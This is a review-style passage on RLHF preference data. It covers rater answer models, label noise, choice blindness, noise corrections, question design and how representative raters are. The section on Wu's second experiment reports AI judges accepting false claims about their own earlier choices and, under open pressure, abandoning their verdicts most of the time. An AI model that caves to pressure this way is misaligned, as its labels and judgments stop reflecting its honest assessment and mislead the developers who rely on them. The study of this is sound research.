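Drago and colleagues give raters four possible answers: A is better, B is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Each reply has a separate utility for each value, such as honesty and kindness. Let d₁ and d₂ be A's utility minus B's on two values. Each answer then gets a strength:

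A is better: (d₁ + d₂) / 2

B is better: −(d₁ + d₂) / 2

Equally good: α

Incomparable: γ × |d₁ − d₂| / √2 + β

The probability of each answer is exp(its strength) divided by the sum of exp(strength) over all four answers. α and β set how readily the rater gives the last two answers, and γ sets how strongly she reacts to a conflict between values. This β is not the β in the training objective. With more than two values, |d₁ − d₂| / √2 is replaced by the standard deviation of the differences multiplied by the square root of the number of values.

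The table shows the probabilities with α at 0.5, β at 0 and γ at 1.

| A's advantage on honesty, kindness | A is better | B is better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| 2, −2 | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| 0, 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| 4, 0.2 | 33% | Under 1% | 7% | 60% |

The formula works as intended in the first three rows, but in the last row "incomparable" is the most likely answer even though A wins on both values. This happens because any difference between the two advantages makes "incomparable" more likely, even when both favour A. With two values, keeping γ below about 0.71 prevents this. At γ = 0.5, "A is better" becomes the most likely answer in the last row, but "incomparable" falls from 82% to 53% in the second row. With more than three values, no γ both avoids the fault and meets the model's other requirements.

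Drago and colleagues also prove that a model of this kind can't have a convex loss, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the score gap. On a convex loss, an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck above the lowest point. A convex loss also can't be higher halfway between two points than it is at both of them. In the example, the loss when a rater answers "incomparable" is 0.20 at (2, −2) and at (−2, 2), which is the same pair with the replies swapped, but it is 1.54 halfway between them, at (0, 0).

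The proof covers every model with two or more values that meets three requirements. The model must give the highest probability to a win when one reply is far better on every value, to "equal" when the replies have identical utilities, and to "incomparable" when each reply is far better on some value. The result matters most for simple reward models, because developers already train large neural networks whose loss is not convex in their internal weights.

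Working out which values the raters had in mind is harder. The developer has to decide in advance how many values there are. With two, enough varied comparisons can recover the utilities up to a choice of scale, but can't show which value is honesty and which is kindness. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities produce the same answers. Even with the right utilities, training yields a range of chatbots, each best for a different weighting of the values, and someone still has to choose the weighting.

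Drago and colleagues tested the model on a simulated rater, not on human data. The rater followed their own formula and compared 5,000 pairs of paths through a five-by-five grid. When the rater had two goals, reaching a target cell and staying near the top row, the method recovered both well. When they added a third, avoiding obstacles, the method mixed the goals together. To test the model on people, researchers could take pairs that raters had called equal or incomparable, slightly improve one reply in each, and ask the raters to compare them again. If raters use the two answers as intended, they should now prefer the improved reply in most of the equal pairs but in few of the incomparable ones.

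## What does inconsistent labelling do to the reward model?

Each rater's answer becomes a label recording which reply should score higher. Some labels are wrong because raters misread, guess or follow a habit such as picking the longer reply. The harm to the reward model depends on how many labels are wrong, and even more on whether the errors tend to favour the same kind of reply.

### Random errors and shared errors

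Suppose 80% of raters truly prefer reply A to reply B. With enough accurate labels, the Bradley-Terry score gap is log(80/20), or 1.39. Now suppose a fifth of the labels flip at random. A keeps four-fifths of its own labels and gains a fifth of B's:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The gap falls to log(68/32), or 0.75, but A still scores higher. Random flips move every majority closer to 50%, but they don't reverse it if fewer than half of the labels flip. Developers need nearly four times as many labels to be as confident that most raters prefer A as they would be without the flips, but with enough labels they will get the order right.

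Errors that favour one feature can reverse the order in which the reward model ranks two responses. Suppose B is longer than A, and a fifth of all labels switch from A to B because length impresses the raters. The table gives A's share of the labels and A's score minus B's.

| Raters who truly prefer A | No errors | A fifth of labels flip at random | A fifth of labels switch from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
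| 80% | 80%, gap 1.39 | 68%, gap 0.75 | 60%, gap 0.41 |
| 65% | 65%, gap 0.62 | 59%, gap 0.36 | 45%, gap −0.20 |

Both kinds of error make 20% of the labels wrong, but in the second row B ranks first only when the error is a shared taste for length. Collecting more labels would not help, as with raters under strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this is true even if the raters' errors are independent.

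### Raters who miss a swap

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports three experiments on how labels go wrong and how they affect a reward model trained on them. The first uses a method from a 2005 study in which people chose between two faces and the experimenters secretly swapped their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps, a failure that psychologists call choice blindness.

Wu recruited 50 people online to compare 20 pairs of chatbot replies each, taken from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic. After four of each person's choices, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected on a new page, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why it was better. Raters objected in 18 of the 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One rater chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the reply she had rejected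 as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

The swap came after the rater had chosen, so ordinary labelling software would have recorded the label she intended. The experiment therefore shows that raters don't notice a substitution, or don't report it, but not that they would choose differently if they saw the same pair again. Wu lists that test as future work.

The explanations suggest that some raters remembered their reasons. Judging by content, AI models matched 69 explanations to the reply the rater had originally chosen and 42 to the substitute. Another 71 were too vague to match. Some raters may have noticed the swap and assumed that the website had made a mistake. The swap could also be hard to notice, because the two replies in a pair could differ in as little as about a tenth of their text and the page showed only one of them.

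In the second experiment, fifteen AI judges each compared 200 pairs of replies. The experimenter then falsely told each judge, in a friendly tone, that it had picked the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the judges accepted the claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some judges seem to have relied on rereading their own reasons to catch the error. When the conversation contained only the judge's choice and not its reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen, and for DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

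Open pressure worked much better. The experimenter described the judge's choice correctly, called the other reply much better and asked the judge to reconsider. Half of the 13 judges with usable results gave in at least 91.4% of the time; a coding error spoiled the test for the other two. However, a developer who uses an AI judge for labelling normally asks once and records the answer, so nobody misreports its choice or argues with it. All fifteen models also date from 2025 or earlier.

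### Training on swapped labels

The third experiment measured the effect on reward models directly. Wu trained two models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on HH-RLHF's 160,800 comparisons after swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. Both then scored 8,552 new pairs whose labels were left unchanged.

The average margin, meaning the chosen reply's score minus the rejected one's, halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Accuracy, which is how often the chosen reply scores higher, fell much less. These are the results for the smaller model:

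| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost | Share of the lead over a coin toss lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

Wu calls accuracy "virtually unchanged" and warns that developers who check only accuracy would miss the damage. That description is fair with 10% of labels swapped, but less so with 30%, where the model's accuracy above chance fell by a quarter. Accuracy also doesn't show how many verdicts changed, because pairs the model newly gets right offset pairs it newly gets wrong. The model changed its verdict on 11% of the test pairs with 10% of labels swapped, and on about 20% with 30% swapped.

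The shrinking margin is less worrying than it sounds, because the Bradley-Terry formula predicts it. Swapping a quarter of the labels halves a small score gap, and larger gaps halve with fewer swaps. For example, if 95% of raters prefer A, the gap is 2.94, and swapping 16% of the labels reduces it to 1.42. If all the gaps shrank by half, a developer could restore the original training by halving β, since the trained chatbot depends only on the score divided by β.

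*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports the same shrinkage and finds that it improved calibration. With 30% of the labels in one dataset flipped, the reward model's predictions moved towards 50%, and its calibration error (the gap between its confidence and how often it is right) fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

Random swaps did have one systematic effect, which was to strengthen the smaller model's preference for longer replies. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of labels were wrong. Wu also reports 0.39 at 50%, but this is a rank correlation, so it isn't comparable with the 0.16. When half the labels are swapped, the labels are random and the model can't learn anything about length from them. The preference for longer replies must then come from somewhere else, such as the model's earlier training.

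Wu also swapped labels on either only the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or only the 30% with the smallest. Errors on the small-margin pairs did far more harm. They reduced the average margin to almost zero and changed 40% of the smaller model's verdicts, compared with 23% for errors on the large-margin pairs.

This is surprising, because labels on close pairs should carry little information. Reversing every label moves the gap from 0.20 to −0.20 if raters split 55–45, but from 2.94 to −2.94 if they split 95–5, which should mislead the model much more. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also reports nearly the opposite result. The 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made its reward model worse, and flipping their labels helped. Those researchers thought the weakest labels were mostly wrong already, which may explain part of the difference. Wu links the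 finding to choice blindness, arguing that people miss swaps most often on close pairs, but the evidence for this comes from the AI judges.

The last experiment tested whether bad labels lead to worse replies. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the reply it scored highest. The reward model trained on the original labels then graded the picks. Compared with taking a reply at random, picking from the 64 raised the grade by 0.335 when the model doing the picking was trained on intact labels, and by almost nothing when half of its labels were swapped.

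The reward models' own scores rose with the number of replies in every case, which Wu describes as an illusion of improvement. Even random scores would rise this way, because the highest of 64 numbers can't be lower than the highest of the first 32.

The choice of grader is a bigger limitation. It learned from the same labels as the models it graded, so a high grade shows only that the selected reply fits those labels. If the raters overvalued length, the grader also scores long replies too highly. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong, and the 50 raters in the first experiment agreed with those labels only 56% of the time. Asking people to compare the selected replies would be a better test. Commercial reward models are also larger than those tested, typically with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

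### How much noise can a reward model tolerate?

The same percentage of "noise" can mean different things in different studies. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of swapping them. A random label is right about half the time, so making half the labels random makes only about a quarter of them wrong. The paper's reward model scored 84.3% on the RewardBench test with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them random and 75.7% with half of them random. When every label was random, which is equivalent to swapping half, the score fell to 53.2%. Wu's smaller model was no better than chance with half its labels swapped, but most of the gap between that result and the 75.7% comes from the different definitions of noise.

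With 30% of labels flipped, Shen and colleagues' reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, even though the paper says that reward models are unaffected until 30–40% are flipped. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% would leave it at 55%, barely better than a coin toss. The 79% came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, while a model one-twentieth the size kept 89% on the same data. Larger models therefore don't always tolerate more noise, although Wu's results for two models might suggest that they do.

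A reward model can also judge responses correctly without having learned to do so from the labels. *PaTaRM* (2025) presents a method that remained much more accurate than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model when half the labels were flipped. Such labels contain no information about preferences, so the method's remaining accuracy must have come from the language model it was built on. Other reward models' tolerance of noisy labels probably also comes partly from their underlying language models.

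All these tests use random errors. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) studied a shared bias by simulating 60 raters who tended to prefer replies signed with a woman's name. Between two otherwise equal replies, the typical rater picked the one with the woman's name about 73% of the time. The chatbot signed half its replies with a woman's name before Direct Preference Optimization and 96% afterwards.

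They also trained on labels from 227 real raters. When one reply was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. Training lengthened the chatbot's average reply from 289 to 385 tokens. Some of this may be justified, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated such features to compare reward models' preferences for each one with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of these comparisons, and the researchers traced the disagreement to imbalances in the training data.

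### What each correction assumes

A method that corrects labelling errors has to assume something about them, because the labels don't show which ones are wrong. A 68–32 split could come from an 80–20 split with a fifth of the labels on each side flipped, or from a real 68–32 disagreement with no errors.

The simplest approach assumes that every label has the same known chance ε of being flipped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a robust version of Direct Preference Optimization:

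corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label as given) − ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε at 0.2, this correction turns a 68% share into (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6, or 80%, recovering the original majority. But if the developer sets ε to 0.2 and the raters made no errors, a unanimous pair gets a share of 133%, which no score gap is large enough to fit. The correction also leaves a 50% share at 50%, so it can restore the size of a gap but can't put A back on top after a shared bias has reversed the order. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses a different kind of loss to resist flips that are equally likely in both directions. Its test used 10–40% random flips, which met that condition by design.

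Some methods try to find the individual labels that are wrong. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) assumes that an accurate model would assign a very low probability to a flipped label, so its method gives less weight to labels with low probability. This suits plain factual mistakes. When raters split 55–45 on a pair of answers, however, neither label is improbable, and when they split 95–5, the method can mistake the minority's sincere views for errors.

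In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave out labels that conflict with those on similar replies. They assume that correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones, and acknowledge that this may fail when errors follow a pattern. If all raters favoured longer replies, for example, that bias would produce consistent labels. They also ran software that flags doubtful labels. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF but under 4% of HelpSteer, another human dataset, though a flagged label could be either a mistake or an unusual opinion.

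A developer can also drop the close pairs. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a first reward model, kept the pairs with large gaps between its scores, and trained a better model on those. They calculate that measuring how raters split on a close pair to within 10 percentage points would take 28 to 97 labels, depending on the split and the confidence required, which is too expensive for a whole dataset. GPT-4 judged 512 pairs 12 times each, and its answers were more consistent on pairs with larger score gaps.

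But the first reward model learned from the same labels. If those labels favour longer replies, the model may give its largest score gaps to pairs in which one reply is much longer. Dropping close pairs also removes many of the questions on which people's values differ. Dropping raters can change verdicts too, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that it reversed 18.6% of harm verdicts. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) keeps every pair but gives less weight to those whose score gap is easily disturbed during training. Its method did better than rival methods both when labels were flipped at random and when they were flipped to favour shorter replies, but it still assumes that pairs with easily disturbed gaps are more likely to be mislabelled.

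Error rates probably vary from pair to pair, since a missed instruction is easier to spot than a slightly colder tone. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore trains a network to estimate the chance that each pair's label was flipped, based on the pair's content and how the two replies relate. The method assumes that a Bradley-Terry preference existed before the flip, so it cannot represent a rater who has no preference.

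In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to estimate these varying error rates, so they use a small set of clean labels. They simulated errors in ratings of single replies and kept 5% of the data clean. On HelpSteer, the corrected reward model explained 34% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 10% when it assumed a single error rate throughout. With no correction, it did worse than always guessing the average rating.

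In real data, someone has to decide which labels are clean. The same paper gives an example in which one reply offers practical help and another offers empathy. It says both are reasonable, but then supposes that the "true preference" is for practical help and counts choices of the empathetic reply as noise. If a rater found the two incomparable and picked the empathetic reply, that choice would also count as noise.

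Ferrara and colleagues prove that no quantity of labels is enough to tell a bias that all raters share from a feature that really makes replies better. Their method gives each rater a number for how strongly she favours a feature that the developer has named, such as length. Comparing these numbers shows which raters favour length more than others do. But if the developer raises the value of length in the reward by 1 and lowers every rater's bias towards it by 1, the predicted choices stay the same, so the labels fit both versions equally well.

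The developer therefore has to choose how common the feature should be, and by default the method keeps it about as common as it was before training. This removed 81–95% of the shift caused by the simulated raters' biases and about half of the extra length caused by the real ones. Features that the developer doesn't name stay in the chatbot and may even grow. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can push training towards another. When Ferrara and colleagues tried an older correction for length at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens and the share with formatting such as headings and lists rose to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary training. They suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgments by raters known to be unbiased, which would require a more trustworthy way of asking raters for their preferences.

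## Can better questions make answers steadier?

Developers can change how raters answer, what they know about the user, and the order in which they see the replies. Most experiments on these changes measure whether raters agree more with one another, or whether the reward model trained on their answers does better on a benchmark. Very few have the same rater answer the same question twice, so most evidence about steadiness is indirect.

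### Scores or comparisons?

Unlike scores, comparisons don't require raters to turn an opinion into a number, but they record only which reply is better.

In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people scored replies from 1 to 7 and separately compared the same replies in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers turned the scores into preferences, so that a 5 beats a 4, and found that the two formats gave different results for 58% of 500 pairs.

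Many of these disagreements weren't reversals. A pair also counted as a disagreement if raters gave both replies a 7, the top score, and then preferred one of them, and raters gave many replies a 7. The two formats gave different results mostly on pairs that raters saw as close. Raters also often disagreed with each other when using the same format. On comparisons, a fourth rater matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only one of the two verdicts was "equal".

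The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI model's comparisons and another on its scores, then used each to pick the best of several replies. When people judged the picks by comparison, the comparison-trained model's picks led the original chatbot's replies by 11.2 points, and the score-trained model's picks led by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who trains and tests in the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

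In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) found a much closer match, with a correlation of 0.90 between preferences and differences in helpfulness scores. Three to five raters judged each pair of replies. They scored both replies on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which was slightly better, better or much better. Raters could reject both replies, but the researchers didn't allow ties because they wanted raters to look harder for differences.

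These raters gave their scores and preferences in the same task, so they may have tried to make the two match. The researchers also averaged three raters' answers, which removes some noise. But when two replies had the same helpfulness score, the raters still favoured one overall in 45.5% of cases. The comparisons seem to have captured differences that the five-point scale missed.

Both formats produced good reward models. On RewardBench, the best model trained on scores reached 93.0%, and the best trained only on comparisons reached 92.7%. Training on scores and then comparisons reached 93.7%. Neither study had raters rank a longer list of replies, which would have made their answers transitive even if their preferences were not.

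### How much better, and why?

Asking how much better a reply is should help a developer separate firm preferences from weak ones. Wang and colleagues used the answers to weight each comparison:

loss = −m × log P(chosen over rejected)

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times. It raised accuracy on RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7%. Another method, which pushed the score gap to be at least as large as m, stayed at 91.5%.

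Weighting preferences by strength can change which reply wins. Suppose 40 raters find reply A much better than B, and 60 find B slightly better. Under the ordinary loss, B scores higher by log(60/40), or 0.41. If "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better", the weighted totals are 120 for A and 60 for B, so A scores higher by log(120/60), or 0.69. That result may be right if the 40 raters care more, but a rater who calls everything "much better" also gets three times the influence.

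A developer could instead discard every "slightly better" answer. In the three-day repeat test described earlier, this would have raised the repeat rate from 68% to 74%, though the sample was small. In the example with 100 raters, it would leave 40 votes for A and none for B, so the reward model would be trained on a unanimous win for A even though most raters leaned towards B. Discarding weak answers, like dropping close pairs, mainly affects hard cases. As chatbots improve, more of their replies will be close in quality, and a reward model trained only on clear wins will have seen few examples of the distinctions it needs to make. The loss above keeps more of this information by giving weak answers a third of the weight.

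Wang and colleagues kept the "slightly better" answers but dropped pairs that divided raters. They used a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Answers included | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All answers | 0.489 |
| The three most similar answers per pair, without pairs where these were still far apart | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs whose average rounded to zero | 0.878 |

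Some of this increase is automatic. If five raters chose between two replies by tossing coins, at least three of them would have to agree, so keeping the three most similar answers would produce perfect agreement. The filters also removed about 30% of the pairs, including some where two raters slightly preferred one reply and the third slightly preferred the other.

Asking for written reasons might make raters think harder before they choose, but this study had no comparison group because all its raters had to explain their preferences. The explanations didn't help as training data. A model trained to write an explanation before choosing scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while one trained only on the choice scored 90.0%. The researchers caution that the dataset was small and the explanations had no fixed structure. An explanation is also weak evidence of a settled preference, since raters in the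 choice-blindness experiment praised replies they had rejected.

### One question for each quality

Asking separate questions about accuracy, length and tone should stop a rater from switching between those criteria. The rater whose preferences among three answers about the Roman Republic formed a cycle would have given one consistent ranking on accuracy and another on length. However, someone then has to combine the rankings.

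Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, show what an overall comparison can miss. In their example, 60% of people prefer a comfortable self-driving car, A, to a fast one, B. A third option, R, behaves like A half the time and like B the other half. If people judged R by averaging the results for its two parts, it would beat A only

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 40% = 45%

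of the time. In the example, however, a majority prefers R to both A and B, because it does acceptably well on both comfort and speed. The researchers report a similar pattern in a study with real users.

Their method asks about each quality separately and looks for a mix that meets a target, such as winning at least 40% of comparisons on both comfort and speed. In the user study, people preferred the resulting mix to one based on overall comparisons alone. But the designer chooses the target, and a different target could produce a different mix.

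Separate scores didn't improve the reward models in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Training on all five qualities gave 92.4% on RewardBench, compared with 93.0% for helpfulness alone.

### Who is asking?

Raters often have to guess who wrote a prompt. Suppose 60% of the people who ask how antibiotics work are laypeople and 40% are medical students. For a layperson, a simple reply A scores 2 points higher than a technical reply B, and for a student it scores 2 points lower. If raters know who is asking, they pick the more suitable reply 88% of the time, and two raters agree 79% of the time. If raters with the same standards each have to imagine the user, and imagine a layperson 60% of the time, they pick A 58% of the time, and two raters agree only 51% of the time.

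The gain in practice has been smaller. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) added invented details about the user to ambiguous prompts, such as high blood pressure for "Is coffee good for you?" Agreement between human raters rose by about 3 to 5 points, but the increase was statistically significant in only some of the tests. Raters and AI judges also mentioned style less often when they explained their choices. However, the raters who saw the details had to check each reply against them before choosing, and this extra step could account for some of the improvement.

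Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, a paper for the 2024 NeurIPS conference, divide the task into two steps: establish the context, then ask which reply is better in it. They prove that

error in the score gap ≤ error within each context + error in guessing the context

In the antibiotics example, the true average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2, or 0.4. If a reward model has both gaps right but uses 50% as the share of users who are students, it will estimate an average gap of zero, and all of that error comes from the wrong estimate of the context.

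To test the second step, the researchers built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply wins if the essay should cover nutrition and history, and the other wins if it should cover the effect on the food industry. People checked 100 examples from each of two versions of the dataset and agreed with the intended answers 97% and 95% of the time. The researchers cite agreement of about 65% for ordinary comparisons. Adding context would probably help less with real prompts, because GPT-4 Turbo generated these examples and the researchers designed the process to make the answer easy once the context was known.

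They also tested their reward model on 1,000 real choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena.

| Context given to the reward model | Agreement with the visitor's choice |
|---|---|
| None | 77.2% |
| GPT-4's guess from the prompt and the two replies | 78.1% |
| GPT-4's guess after also seeing the visitor's choice | 90.9% |

The last figure is too optimistic, because the context can give away the answer. The second figure shows that an AI model's guess about the user helped little. Asking the user might help more, if the reward model uses what the user says. When Pitis and colleagues said that the user wanted a bad answer, the reward model should mostly have rejected the visitor's preferred reply. The model they started from still picked that reply 65% of the time, and their own version picked it 52% of the time.

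### What raters believe about the system

Raters may also judge the same behaviour differently depending on what they think the system can do. For example, a fast route along a cliff is a good choice for a car that never slips but a bad choice for a car that often does.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched it drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

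People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving. In random pairs with one person from each group, ignoring ties, the person who saw the crash would give the more cautious answer about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from people who watched no video. The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants, and only answers they gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary answers could be different.

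The researchers used a simulation to show why such beliefs matter for training. An agent crossed a grid with cliffs, and simulated raters made different assumptions about what share of its moves would be random. When the agent made no random moves, its average return was 7.92 if the raters knew this and 3.47 if they assumed half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, it did better with raters who knew this (−7.36) than with raters who assumed none were (−8.45). But when 10% of the moves were random, raters who wrongly assumed none were produced the best result.

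Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a system's known limits, or showing them how the latest version behaves. For a chatbot, this could mean telling raters how often it invents facts, since a rater who expects errors may prefer cautious replies. No one has tested whether this would make raters' answers steadier.

Raters may also answer strategically. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow. Such answers reflect what raters think the system should learn, which may differ from the replies they would choose for themselves.

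### Lessons from surveys

*Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) compares labelling with answering a questionnaire. Researchers have tested some lessons from surveys in AI labelling, mostly on simpler tasks such as flagging offensive tweets.

| Finding or advice from surveys | Evidence from labelling |
|---|---|
| Use plain words and define terms in the question, because people rarely open links | Eckman and colleagues knew of no tests |
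| Ask about each item separately | Raters flagged more tweets when hate speech and offensive language had separate screens, and models trained on these labels did better |
| Earlier questions affect later answers | Raters flagged fewer tweets as they went on |
| People take more shortcuts in long surveys | Fatigue may explain the decline in flagged tweets, but the experiment couldn't test the cause |
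| "Don't know" may record a real lack of opinion or offer an easy way out | Under 3% chose it in one experiment, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change |
| Examples can narrow what people consider | Raters sometimes relied too heavily on the examples in their instructions |

The result for "don't know" suggests that raters won't abuse the option, at least on tweets. They might choose it more often when comparing two medical explanations, or two replies that are each better on a different value.

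In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters preferred the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The researchers couldn't tell whether raters favoured whatever they read last or better models had written more of the second replies. Putting the replies in random order would separate these explanations. It would also turn any habit of picking the second reply into random error, which favours neither reply.

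Randomising the order of the prompts stops one prompt from always following a shocking one. But it conflicts with active learning, in which software chooses the next comparison based on earlier answers. Randomising also doesn't prevent fatigue. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend short tasks or small batches to reduce fatigue.

Repeated items measure steadiness directly but don't improve it. Under Ghafouri and colleagues' plan to repeat 500 of 10,000 judgments, if raters gave the same answer on 70% of the repeats, that figure would have a margin of error of about 4 points. If 50 raters shared the work, each would repeat only 10 items, and the margin for one rater would be about 28 points. The repeats would show how steady the raters were as a group but couldn't reliably identify the unsteady ones. Many projects instead insert items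 with known answers, which can catch careless raters, but a rater can pass all of these and still have no preference between two good replies.

### Giving some answers more weight

A developer could also give more weight to answers from reliable raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that give each rater a reliability number. If we call it b, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

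P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (r_A − r_B)))

With a score gap of 1, a rater with b = 2 picks A 88% of the time, and a rater with b = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. One answer from the first rater provides about seven times as much information about the gap as one from the second. A rater with b = 0 is guessing, so her answers don't affect the model's estimate of the gap.

This works if raters have the same preferences and differ only in how carefully they apply them. A rater who always prefers brief replies will also get a low b if most others prefer warm ones. One number per rater also can't show how a rater changes during a shift, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish from lasting differences between raters.

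Asking raters how confident they are in each answer would produce a weight for that answer. Confidence differs from strength of preference, because a rater can be certain that one reply is only slightly better. Dandekar and colleagues kept only their participants' most confident answers, but they didn't test whether those answers were steadier. The case for weighting by confidence is therefore still mostly theoretical.

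### When agreement rises and validity falls

The main objection to better questions is that they can replace raters' preferences with the designer's. If a company tells its raters to pick the shorter reply every time, they will agree almost perfectly and their answers will be stable, transitive and complete, but the reward model will only learn to score replies by length.

Kraus and Kroll repeat an example from a 1999 paper by Potter and Levine-Donnerstein. Researchers at UCLA classified television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting high agreement. They got it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action crime series, and few viewers would have agreed with that grouping.

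Strict rules suit some questions better than others. Kraus and Kroll would resolve disagreements about plain facts, such as how often a name appears in a document. When a judgment depends on people's own beliefs, they recommend practice rounds and clear instructions but not exhaustive definitions. They would keep any disagreement that remains. In their study, 80 people judged whether questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. Everyone had definitions and a practice question, but agreement was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

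Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the formula that the training algorithm assumes. They used driving games in which each move, coin and destination was worth a fixed number of points. Some people saw the quantities in the formula, some were trained to apply it, and others answered a reworded question. The first two methods worked well, although people trained in one game didn't always apply the formula in another, perhaps because applying it was too tiring. Rewording the question worked only for some formulas and settings.

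The researchers say they changed how people expressed their preferences, not what people wanted. This is plausible in a game, where the points define a good result. When a rater compares a frank reply with a kind one, nobody has an independent score to check her answer against, so training her could change her standard without anyone noticing.

A company may still want a strict rubric, for example to enforce its policy on medical advice. If it claims that the labels represent users' preferences, it should check them against users' choices. It could give half the raters the rubric, ask the other half which reply is better, and have the people who wrote the prompts choose too. A rubric that clarifies the question should bring raters closer to those users. If raters agree more with one another but not with those users, the company has measured how well raters follow its rules.

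## Do raters answer as the public would?

A company's raters can be consistent, careful and in agreement, and still prefer different replies than the public does. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal. Reply A sets out both sides and declines to choose, and reply B gives an opinion. Raters might pick A more often than survey respondents do because the raters differ from them as a group, perhaps by being younger or more used to chatbots. Or the raters might be following a guideline that rewards neutrality, while the respondents give their own view. Or the survey might have asked a different question, such as whether chatbots should be open about their views, which people can answer without picturing either reply.

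A study could separate the first two causes by showing the same pairs of replies to three groups: raters applying the company's guidelines, similar raters giving their own view, and a probability sample of the public, in which everyone has a known chance of selection. If the groups picked reply A 75%, 60% and 49% of the time, the instructions would account for 15 points of the 26-point gap and the choice of people for 11. No published study appears to have compared raters with a probability sample on the same replies, so the size of these effects in practice is unknown.

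*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) made a less direct comparison, between survey respondents and seven reward models. The models scored every answer option for multiple-choice questions from surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center, and Elle converted the scores into percentages. These percentages were closest to the answers of people from the American South with less formal education. The order of demographic groups from closest to furthest was similar across the models, with an average correlation of 0.67.

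This is weak evidence about raters, partly because at least one of the models was trained on AI ratings as well as human ones. The measure also favours models that score all options equally. If the public splits 55–45 on a question with two options, a model that scores both equally gets 0.95 out of 1 for closeness, while a model that favours the majority's option by 80–20 gets 0.75. Equal scores could also explain the similar rankings, since a model that gives them will be closest to whichever group is most evenly divided.

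### Who the raters are

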